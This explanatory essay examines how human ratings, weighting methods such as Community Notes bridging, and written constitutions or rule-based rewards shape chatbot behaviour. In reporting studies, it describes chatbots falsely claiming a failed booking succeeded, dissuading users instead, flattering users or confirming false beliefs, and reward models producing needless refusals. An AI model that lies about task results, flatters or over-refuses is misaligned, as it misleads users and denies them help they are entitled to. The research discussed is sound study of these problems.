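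Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but this did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. They also tried using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. The model had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and when trained with the filter it stopped lying about this but learned to talk users out of booking.

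The researchers wrote the rules for how the susceptible users would rate, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It shows what this kind of training can produce if they exist. That is a reason to check separately how a model treats vulnerable people, because an average over all users hides how it treats them.

### What real ratings reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used an AI model to flag conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These included conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution or wrote every message the user sent to a romantic interest. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average.

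The share of positive ratings was well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that the user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later felt that "it wasn't me". But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit this behavior. This barely changed the rate of harmful answers. So the reward model didn't favor such answers the way users seemed to, but it did little to discourage them.

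Agreement is often the right response, so a study that counts all agreement as flattery will exaggerate the problem. To avoid this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, first classified whether each user's claim was true. They then measured, in comparisons from three datasets, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

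| Dataset | Who rated | Gap for all claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps are modest, and many come from cases where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers in their own conversations, as ChatGPT users do. Agreeable answers did especially well there when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship. The datasets contain different conversations and answers, so the raters' role may not be the only reason for the difference.

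Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found support for OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often memory causes flattery in practice.

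### How much flattery comes from ratings?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that earlier research was too quick to blame sycophancy on preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

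In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Yang and colleagues found that models at the same early stage often gave way. These models aren't built for conversation, so the results may depend on how researchers set up the test. In both studies, the main cause of models giving way could be the training examples rather than the ratings.

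Discounting ratings therefore won't remove all flattery. But neither study tested a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model's behavior can change a lot between versions even when the broad stages of training are the same.

Replacing users with AI judges doesn't guarantee an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 pleasant-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model write grading rubrics for them. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when trained on these rubrics, compared with 36.9% when trained on rubrics that rewarded the opposite values.

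### Is it paternalistic to override what users like?

Adults are entitled to enjoy praise, and a company that ignores their ratings for their own good may seem to be treating them like children. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 10% of the user discussions it examined were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behavior. One user, writing as a mental health professional, defended ChatGPT's affirming style. Another trusted its praise, became convinced that a project would succeed, and later felt foolish.

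The woman with the business plan asked whether it was any good, and she liked the answer because she took it for an honest opinion. Her thumbs-up was not a request for flattery, which weakens the objection, and telling her about the flaw gives her what she asked for. Her rating also affects other people. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and training on their combined ratings changes the default model for all of them, including those who want blunt criticism.

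The objection is stronger when people know what they are getting. Someone grieving may want comfort and no advice, and a company has little reason to refuse. OpenAI said it would let users choose among several default personalities, besides the custom instructions they could already write. Such a choice is better evidence of a considered preference than a thumbs-up on one answer. It can set the model's tone without permitting it to confirm false claims.

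A company might also attribute its own views to users and call them considered preferences. It can guard against this by asking the users again later. The case against flattery depends partly on their answers, unlike the case against prejudice. An employer has to refuse a racist customer's demands however long the customer has thought about them, but if users still preferred a certain kind of praise after seeing its effects, a developer would have much less reason to discount their ratings.

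### Discounting thumbs without ignoring users

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" but did not explain how it would measure this. One way is to ask users for a second rating a week later. A developer could do this for a small sample of conversations and use the results to correct the immediate ratings of the rest. Suppose 80% of flattering answers in the sample get a thumbs-up immediately and 55% a week later, while plain answers get 70% and 68%. The developer could then subtract 25 points from the approval rate of flattering answers and two from that of plain ones, which would put plain answers ahead.

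Many users wouldn't reply to a later request for a rating, and those who did might be unusually pleased or angry. A later rating also doesn't help if the user still believes something false, as in the Claude conversations. Asking once the facts are known works better. A user who has reached the airport and found no ticket will no longer approve of the chatbot that claimed to have booked one. Developers can wait for the facts with bookings, computer code or exam preparation, but there may never be a clear answer about whether someone should have left a partner. Results also depend partly on luck, so good advice can get a bad rating.

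A developer can also give immediate ratings a minor role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Comparisons by trained annotators provided the main reward, because data from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta used predicted thumbs up only to help select example answers for training. It also learned to limit how hard it trained against its reward models. When they favored one new version unusually strongly on users' conversations, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. But Meta's goal was engagement, so these safeguards might not catch flattery that keeps people chatting.

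Finally, developers can use thumbs ratings solely to find faults. A thumbs-down would send the conversation to a reviewer, and a thumbs-up would give the model no reward, so users' praise would no longer reinforce flattery. The reviewer has to check whether the answer was at fault, because users also click thumbs-down when a model correctly tells them they are wrong. If the developer trained the model directly to avoid thumbs-down ratings, the model could learn to stop correcting people.

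Thumbs would still miss some serious faults. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes tests in which people readily used thumbs to report an unhelpful answer. When the answer was potentially harmful, some looked for another way to report it, especially if they thought thumbs were only for voting. Adding a flag beside the thumbs confused some participants, who couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A developer who relies on thumbs to find faults therefore has to make clear that clicking one can lead to a detailed report.

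## Community Notes and other ways of weighting raters

After collecting ratings, a developer can still decide how much each one counts. The largest public experiment in weighting ratings is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. An algorithm then shows everyone the notes that raters who usually disagree with each other find helpful, an approach known as bridging.

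### How a note earns publication

Twitter launched the program as Birdwatch in January 2021, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the algorithm. A rater can call a note helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

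The constant reflects how generous raters are overall, and leniency is how much more generous this rater is than the rest. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The algorithm has no data on anyone's politics. It picks the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, and two people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with viewpoint scores of opposite sign. A note is shown publicly only if its helpfulness term reaches 0.40.

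Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint score of +1 and 20 have a score of −1. The constant is 0.2, and no rater is unusually lenient. The larger group loves note A and the smaller group rejects it, while both groups like note B moderately.

| | Camp of 80 | Camp of 20 | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

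For note A, helpfulness plus viewpoint must equal 0.8 to match the first camp's ratings, and helpfulness minus viewpoint must equal −0.2 to match the second camp's. Note A's helpfulness is therefore 0.3 and its viewpoint is 0.5. X publishes note B but not note A, even though note A has the higher average rating.

If only the larger camp had rated note A, no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the note was helpful or merely partisan. Twitter settled such cases by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint. The total penalty is smallest when about 0.13 of the 0.8 that needs explaining is assigned to helpfulness and 0.67 to viewpoint, so the note stays hidden until someone from the other camp likes it too.

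The 2022 version then removed about half of all raters and ran the calculation again. To stay in, a rater had to match the provisional verdict on at least 66% of the notes that counted toward the test, and raters who also wrote notes needed a good record as authors.

### What bridging achieves and what it leaves out

Twitter first tested the notes in surveys of its users. In December 2021, people who saw a note picked by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes picked because at least 84% of raters called them helpful reduced agreement by 22%. In April 2022, the figure for bridging was 26%. Twitter had used the December results to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect, but it had also lowered the threshold for notes in the April survey.

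Published notes reduce sharing. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts and compared those that received a note with weighted blends of similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by 45.7% once the note appeared, but by only 11.4% over the life of the post, because much of the sharing had already happened. *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, from the University of Giessen, reports a larger drop of 61.2% after a note appears, and also finds that notes often appear after a post's most viral stage.

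These studies measure the effects of published notes, but most notes are never published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite figures showing that X published 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Some of the rest were surely bad, so to estimate how many were good, the researchers ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. The algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes when every simulated rater rated every note. With ratings as sparse and uneven as they are on X, it missed more than 40% in every condition tested, even with honest raters.

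Community Notes performs worst on political subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analyzed 1.9 million notes and found that the algorithm correctly identified the main political divides across 13 countries. As a result, it published too few notes on polarizing subjects, including recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Raters may never endorse a true note about a contested election claim if it embarrasses their side.

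Bridging corrects for raters who answer a different question from the one X asked, such as whether a note helps their side. It needs many ratings, with the same people judging many of the same notes. It may wrongly discount raters who are right about something the other camp refuses to accept.

It also depends on who chooses to rate. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were also the most partisan. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ten most active of some 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their status. Some turnover is unavoidable when notes are close to a threshold, but that is a large effect for ten people to have.

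### Bridging in a reward model

The same formula could in principle score a chatbot's answers. When a rater compares two answers side by side, the constant and the rater's leniency cancel out because they apply equally to both. That leaves the difference in the answers' quality, plus the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the difference in the answers' viewpoints. A developer could fit both parts and train the chatbot only on quality.

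The small number of ratings per answer is an obstacle. Notes on X average more than 80 ratings each, whereas many answers in a comparison dataset have a single rater, so the reward model would have to predict from the text alone which camp an answer appeals to.

A more serious problem is that bridging can strengthen the effect of a prejudice. In the example above, a note's helpfulness depends on the midpoint between the two camps, whatever their size. Suppose the camp of 20 marks down every note in a certain dialect by 0.4, and the camp of 80 does not. The average rating falls by 0.08, but the helpfulness term falls by 0.2. A note needs support from both camps to score well, so a prejudiced camp can hold it back even when that camp is small. If both camps share the prejudice, the helpfulness term includes the whole penalty and the viewpoint term removes none of it.

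In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the separate preferences of 2,387 raters in the *Community Alignment* dataset and calculated how well various training methods would serve each of them. Under ordinary RLHF, some raters would do worse than if the chatbot picked between answers at random. The researchers then calculated the best average outcome for raters that kept everyone at or above a chosen floor. Like bridging, this limits how far training can please one group at another's expense.

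Raising the welfare floor lowered average welfare, mostly because a few raters were hard to satisfy. Finding the best solution under a floor is mathematically equivalent to maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. That extra weight could go to students who need to hear about financial aid or to prejudiced raters, so a developer would still have to decide whom the floor should protect.

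### Judging raters by whether they agree

Twitter's filter counts raters as good if they agree with the final verdict. In September 2022 the company extended this idea with Rating Impact, a score that rises when a rater's judgment matches the verdict and falls when it does not. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this taught raters to guess the verdict. Afterward, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center. They also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes. The evidence fits strategic conformity but does not prove it, because Twitter widened the program and relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time.

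Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose judgments are predictable once the algorithm has allowed for their viewpoint and leniency, so a consistent dissenter would keep his influence. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that any such rule would also favor a partisan who always votes the party line, because he is extremely predictable. They prefer to weight raters by how closely their ratings follow a note's helpfulness after removing the effect of viewpoint. On 45 million real ratings, their method matched the existing algorithm's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. But their measure of helpfulness still comes from other raters, so people who share a prejudice across party lines would make one another look reliable.

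The standard method for estimating reliability is much older. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene wanted to combine the opinions of several doctors about the same patients without knowing which opinion was correct. Their method works in a loop:

1. Guess the true answer for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Count how often each rater matches those guesses, separately for each kind of answer.
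3. Guess the true answers again, giving more weight to raters with better records.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

In the simplest case, where a rater is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the weight is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Someone who clicks at random gets zero. A rater who has confused the two buttons and is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so the method can still recover useful information from their ratings.

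This works very well against carelessness and misunderstanding, and it requires only that several people rate each item and that each person rates many items. But it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose five people judge 200 answers, 100 in standard English and 100 in a dialect. Two of the raters are always right. The other three are right about the answers in standard English but call every answer in the dialect bad.

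| Answers | Three prejudiced raters | Two fair raters | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good, standard English | Good | Good | Good |
| 50 bad, standard English | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 50 good, dialect | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 50 bad, dialect | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The prejudiced raters match the majority every time, so the method scores them as perfect. The fair raters match it on 150 of 200 answers, so they look 75% accurate. In a simple vote the fair raters had two votes out of five, but the second round of guessing gives them no influence over the disputed answers.

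The method would still fail with a better starting guess. Treating the prejudiced verdicts as the truth fits the data better than treating the fair ones as the truth, because three independent raters would hardly ever make the same 50 mistakes by chance. Two pharmacists who spotted a dangerous dosage that three lay raters had missed would lose their influence in the same way.

The developer can avoid this circularity by testing raters on items whose right answers are already known, much as universities could check student ratings against exam results. The test items have to include good answers in the dialect, because the three prejudiced raters will get full marks if every item is in standard English.

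### Choosing whose judgment counts

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that there is a right answer. There may be no right answer to whether a joke about a religion is offensive, in which case the result depends on whom the developer asks. Gordon, Lam and colleagues made that choice explicit in *Jury Learning* (2022). They trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment, using the comment's text and the rater's earlier ratings and background. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit this description from the dataset, predicts their verdicts and reports the typical result.

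Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up a fifth of raters, and 80% of that group would call it toxic, compared with 30% of everyone else. In the full pool, 40% of raters call the comment toxic, so under majority rule it stays up. If the developer gives the insulted group half the seats on a jury, the share rises to 55% and the comment comes down. When Gordon and colleagues asked people with experience of moderating online communities to compose their own juries, those juries changed 14% of the classifications.

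Of the methods in this section, jury learning deals most directly with sincere preferences that should count for less or not at all. It sets out the decision in a list of seats that anyone can read and object to, rather than hiding it in a formula. But it provides no criteria for choosing the jury, and the software would work just as well if a developer seated only people who share the company's politics.

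It also needs far more information about raters than most datasets contain, including personal details that some raters would rather not give. Its predictions will be worst for groups with few raters, who are often the people the developer wanted to hear from. The software may also attribute a group's majority opinion to a member who disagrees with it.

A rater's background can be a poor guide to their judgment, as Sap and colleagues found when they compared Black and white raters of posts in dialect. A developer worried about dialect would do better to choose jurors by testing how they treat it.

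### Paired audits

A paired audit measures a prejudice by changing only the feature that should not matter. The developer takes an answer and makes a second version in another dialect or with a different name. Each rater sees only one version, chosen at random, because raters who saw both would realize the purpose and try to appear unprejudiced. Any gap in the average ratings is the effect of the change, and the developer can subtract it from real ratings.

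With side-by-side comparisons, both versions can compete against the same third answer. Suppose all three are equally good, and a fifth of raters always reject the dialect while the rest choose at random. The standard English version wins 50% of its comparisons and the dialect version 40%. On the reward model's scale, the penalty is the difference in the logarithms of the odds:

ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.405

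The developer adds 0.405 to the score of every answer in the dialect. In the earlier example of a slightly better dialect answer, the biased minority cut that answer's share of the trained chatbot's replies from 98% to 31%. With β again at 0.1, the correction raises the share to 96%.

The same training magnifies any error in the estimate. If 1,000 people judge each version, the margin of error on the 0.405 is about ±0.18. An overcorrection of that size would make the chatbot choose the dialect version of two equally good answers 85% of the time instead of 50%. With 100,000 judgments of each version, the margin would be a tenth as large, and an overcorrection of that size would raise the rate only to 54%. Paired audits therefore need either a lot of data or training that magnifies errors less.

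It's also hard to audit one rater at a time. If someone judged 20 comparisons of each kind, the estimate of their bias would have a margin of error of about 1.25, three times the size of the gap. So the developer usually has to apply one correction to everybody's ratings, including those from fair raters. This can correct the average, but not if the biased raters judged mostly one type of answer.

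Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, a paired audit can detect a prejudice that every rater shares. It suits raters who let something irrelevant affect their judgment, and it keeps the other information in their ratings. Its weakness is that it assumes the change is irrelevant. If users who write in a dialect want medical answers in standard English, a developer who subtracts that preference overrules the users he meant to protect. Separate audits for medical questions and for fiction would help.

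The two versions also have to be equally well written. Names are easy to swap, but the software translations that Mire and colleagues used did not sound very natural to speakers of the dialect. Correcting for a gap measured on such texts would partly reward clumsy writing. Also, some biases don't shift ratings by a fixed number of points, as the patients' ratings of doctors showed.

### Raters who exaggerate to sway the result

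All these methods become less reliable when raters know how they work and want a particular result. In a case described by Columbia Journalism Review, a note refuting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy earned helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

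Bridging makes such campaigns harder, since votes from one camp mainly change the viewpoint term. But the algorithm treats new raters as politically neutral until it has data to the contrary, and a neutral rater's vote counts fully toward helpfulness, so new accounts are useful to an attacker. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, 5% to 20% of raters acting together could keep targeted notes from appearing.

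Raters who simply marked down everything helpful did even more damage once there were enough of them. When they made up less than about a tenth of all raters, the filter caught most of them. At around 12%, they shifted the verdicts so far that the filter no longer flagged them as outliers, and no truly helpful notes were published. Goyal and colleagues added coordinated attacks to real data and found that their weighting substantially reduced the effect, though attackers who knew about the weighting could build up a good record first.

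Raters can exaggerate in RLHF too. Someone with a mild taste for short answers might honestly pick the shorter one 60% of the time. If he picks it every time, a model fitted to his choices will register an overwhelming preference. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, a single rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for raters as a whole by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

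The proposed remedy relies on the median. Suppose five raters would like answers of 100, 200, 200, 300 and 400 words. The mean is 240. If the last rater claims to want 1,200 words, the mean rises to 400, the length he actually wants. The median is 200 whether he lies or not. The method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the data is uncertain. Raters gain almost nothing by lying, provided that each has compared a wide enough range of answers and that the developer can adjust each feature independently.

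Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without such assumptions, any method under which raters can never gain by lying may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of raters. With five raters, that is a fifth. The proof builds on a classic theorem about elections, under which a voting rule is fully lie-proof only if it always follows one particular voter's choice or always chooses between the same two options.

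The worst case may be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a rule that picks a rater at random for each question and uses that rater's answer. Raters gain nothing by lying, because an answer counts only if its rater is picked. On four datasets of real preferences, including the one about chatbot answers, the rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

They also proved that ordinary RLHF has the same average effect as this lottery under certain conditions, and that lying doesn't benefit raters if they always choose the answer they prefer. But the result requires the chatbot to give each answer about as often as its reward score implies, and training with a low β makes it give the favorite nearly every time. The result also covers only choices between two answers, and the earlier example with three showed that lying can benefit raters.

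A drawback of the median is that it ignores how much a rater has at stake. In the earlier example of the chatbot that advises students on college, using the median would stop one rater from exaggerating, but it would also prevent raters who need Pell Grants from showing how much the money matters to them.

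## Written rules that override raters

A developer can also decide in advance that some things will not depend on ratings. Title VII kept hiring from depending on customers' wishes, so Pan Am could not have justified its policy even if 99% of passengers, rather than 79%, had preferred stewardesses. A written rule can limit the influence of raters' preferences in the same way, which statistical weighting cannot, but how firmly it does so depends on where in training the developer applies it.

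### Replacing raters' judgments of harm

Anthropic's early raters judged both how helpful and how harmful answers were. They rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the model trained on their ratings often refused to answer controversial questions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept the human ratings of helpfulness but replaced the ratings of harm with an AI model's judgments. About ten written principles, which they called a constitution, guided those judgments. Training had five steps:

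1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The model criticizes its answer in light of a principle drawn at random and rewrites it, often several times.
3. Developers train a model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each request, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle.
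5. Developers train a reward model on these picks and on the human ratings of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning as usual.

The principles replace the raters in step 4, so the data contains no human comparisons of harm for them to override. But the same reward model also learns from human ratings of helpfulness, which can still raise the score it gives a harmful answer.

Crowdworkers compared the finished models and judged those trained this way less harmful than equally helpful older models trained on human ratings of harm. But the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which counted against the older models.

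Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. The constitution therefore still replaces some feedback from raters. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, alongside hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Principles can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but they leave more to the model's judgment.

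### Adding rules to the raters' score

OpenAI researchers wanted to leave the AI judge less discretion. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a sample safety policy into narrow statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's morals. An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and training adds the result to the ordinary reward:

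total reward = reward model's score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the grader's probability for one statement, and each w is that statement's weight. The reward model in the main experiment had learned only from human ratings of helpfulness. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write answers of varying quality. For requests that the policy said to refuse, it wrote a good refusal, two flawed refusals and a forbidden answer, and it wrote a similar range of answers to acceptable requests. The researchers then adjusted the weights so that the total reward would rank the answers as the policy required, with each answer at least one point ahead of any worse one if possible.

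Suppose the reward model scores instructions for a scam at 2 points and a polite refusal at 0.5. The rule terms must favor the refusal by at least 2.5 points to put it one point ahead. If the reward model scored the forbidden answer to another request 4 points above the refusal, 2.5 points would not be enough. Unlike the statute, a rule added to the reward therefore outweighs raters only up to a limit.

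Mu and colleagues also tried removing the limit by dropping the reward model's score on safety-related requests and using the rules alone. The model then refused acceptable requests slightly more often, which suggests that the ratings contained useful information that the rules lacked.

For comparison, the researchers trained another model on human ratings of safety. Members of the team then judged answers to 353 requests without knowing which model had written them.

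| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Acceptable requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules scored best overall because F1 weights the two percentages equally. A developer who thought one unsafe answer was as bad as five needless refusals would rank the human safety ratings first. On 790 unsafe requests from a public dataset, three automated checks found forbidden content in 4% to 5% of answers from the model trained with rules, compared with about 1% or less from the model trained on human safety ratings.

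Another result is more relevant to biased ratings. Human safety ratings had made the reward model overcautious, and adding the rules to it cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points in a smaller chatbot. The rules corrected much of this overcaution without the researchers having to find out which ratings caused it.

### Rules that users can and cannot waive

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. For example, the model should refuse to help build a bomb however a user asks, but it may insult a user who asks to be roasted.

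OpenAI's defaults for its model include avoiding sycophancy. Users can change the model's tone just by how they write, but they have to ask explicitly for it to depart from defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which OpenAI says "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Under this approach, a grieving user can ask for comfort, but positive ratings for praise, however many, don't justify calling every business plan brilliant.

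Some rules protect users from responses they might like. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) says that in October 2025 the company added a section, with the highest level of authority, on respecting users' ties to the real world. The section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they see it as a companion. High ratings from lonely users would not justify an exception to this rule.

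But the Spec describes the behavior OpenAI wants, and the company still has to train its models to follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update, which flattered users despite a written rule against it, as an example of how models can depart from such documents.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short test conversations to measure how often OpenAI's models comply with its Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The tests cover everyday requests, count every clause equally and include some rules that OpenAI wrote after training the older models. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers and also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading criteria against human labels, but the grader could still have favored answers like its own.

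### The AI judge has biases too

Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't remove human bias, because the judge has learned from human text and often from human ratings. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a model built to rank answers according to the Spec, and acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the rules. For example, the instruction to generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum can support several different rankings, and preferences the judge has already learned may determine which one it produces.

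*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that AI judges also strongly favor structured answers. The rules can add bias too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubric for social harmony in effect rewarded flattery without mentioning it, so a judge could favor flattery by applying the rubric faithfully.

Narrow questions help only if the grader can answer them accurately. Mu and colleagues labeled individual statements themselves and compared AI graders' judgments with those labels. The largest grader matched the labels 93.6% of the time, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. They warn that having AI models give safety feedback could magnify the models' biases, and recommend measuring those biases and also using some human data.

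The remaining errors can hurt one group more than another, even when no rule mentions that group. Suppose a model writes equally polite refusals in standard English and in African American English. The grader gives a 10% probability that the first is judgmental and 30% that the second is. If the penalty for judgmental language is 2 points, the refusal in African American English loses 0.4 points more. With β at 0.1, that difference turns an even split between the dialects into 98% standard English, about the same as when a fifth of human raters always rejected African American English.

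Developers can find this error more easily than a similar bias in an ordinary reward model, because they can give the grader paired texts and see which statement it misjudges. Mu and colleagues point out that a correction to the grader applies to all the data, whereas fixing human ratings may mean discarding them and collecting new ones.

### Who writes the rules?

Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles "fairly ad hoc" and thought a wider group should refine them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public can debate written principles more easily than thousands of crowdworkers' choices. The public can also help write the principles.

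For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample represented the country by age, gender, income and geography, but not necessarily by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. The researchers also screened out people who hadn't heard much about generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and rules that training could not implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

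Software then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller, so a rule supported by 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller would have the support of about 86% of all participants, but it would fail with a score of only 0.67.

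The process protects the smaller camp more than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests in calling the process "a kind of rule by the majority". But it does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own camp. If a religious group made up 2% of participants, both camps could easily approve a rule that every member of the group opposed.

The researchers chose the cutoff to give the public constitution 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own had, so that they could compare the results.

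Some statements failed because few people agreed with them, including one against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion and another that AI should be an ordained minister. Others divided the camps. A statement that put the common good above individual rights was not adopted, nor was one that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The final text also lacks two of the researchers' sample statements, that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and that it should protect free speech even when content is offensive.

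The surviving principles were mostly general enough for nearly everyone to accept. One favors the answer that least "discriminates on race or sexual preference", and another the one "least likely to cause harm to the user or anyone else". The second could count against an answer that pleases a user at the expense of someone they are quarreling with. Anthropic's own constitution at the time also included a principle favoring the answer "least discriminatory based on language", which might cover dialect.

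Neither document mentions flattery. The public one even favors the friendliest answer and the one most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation". Huang and colleagues also didn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict, so the model has to decide whether to be friendly or to correct the user.

They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with the largest improvement for disability, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. This is good evidence that the wording of rules can change behavior. But the test measures whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the given text doesn't answer the question. A model trained to be objective may do well by declining to guess, so its score is weaker evidence of how it treats people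 when it has to choose. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it.

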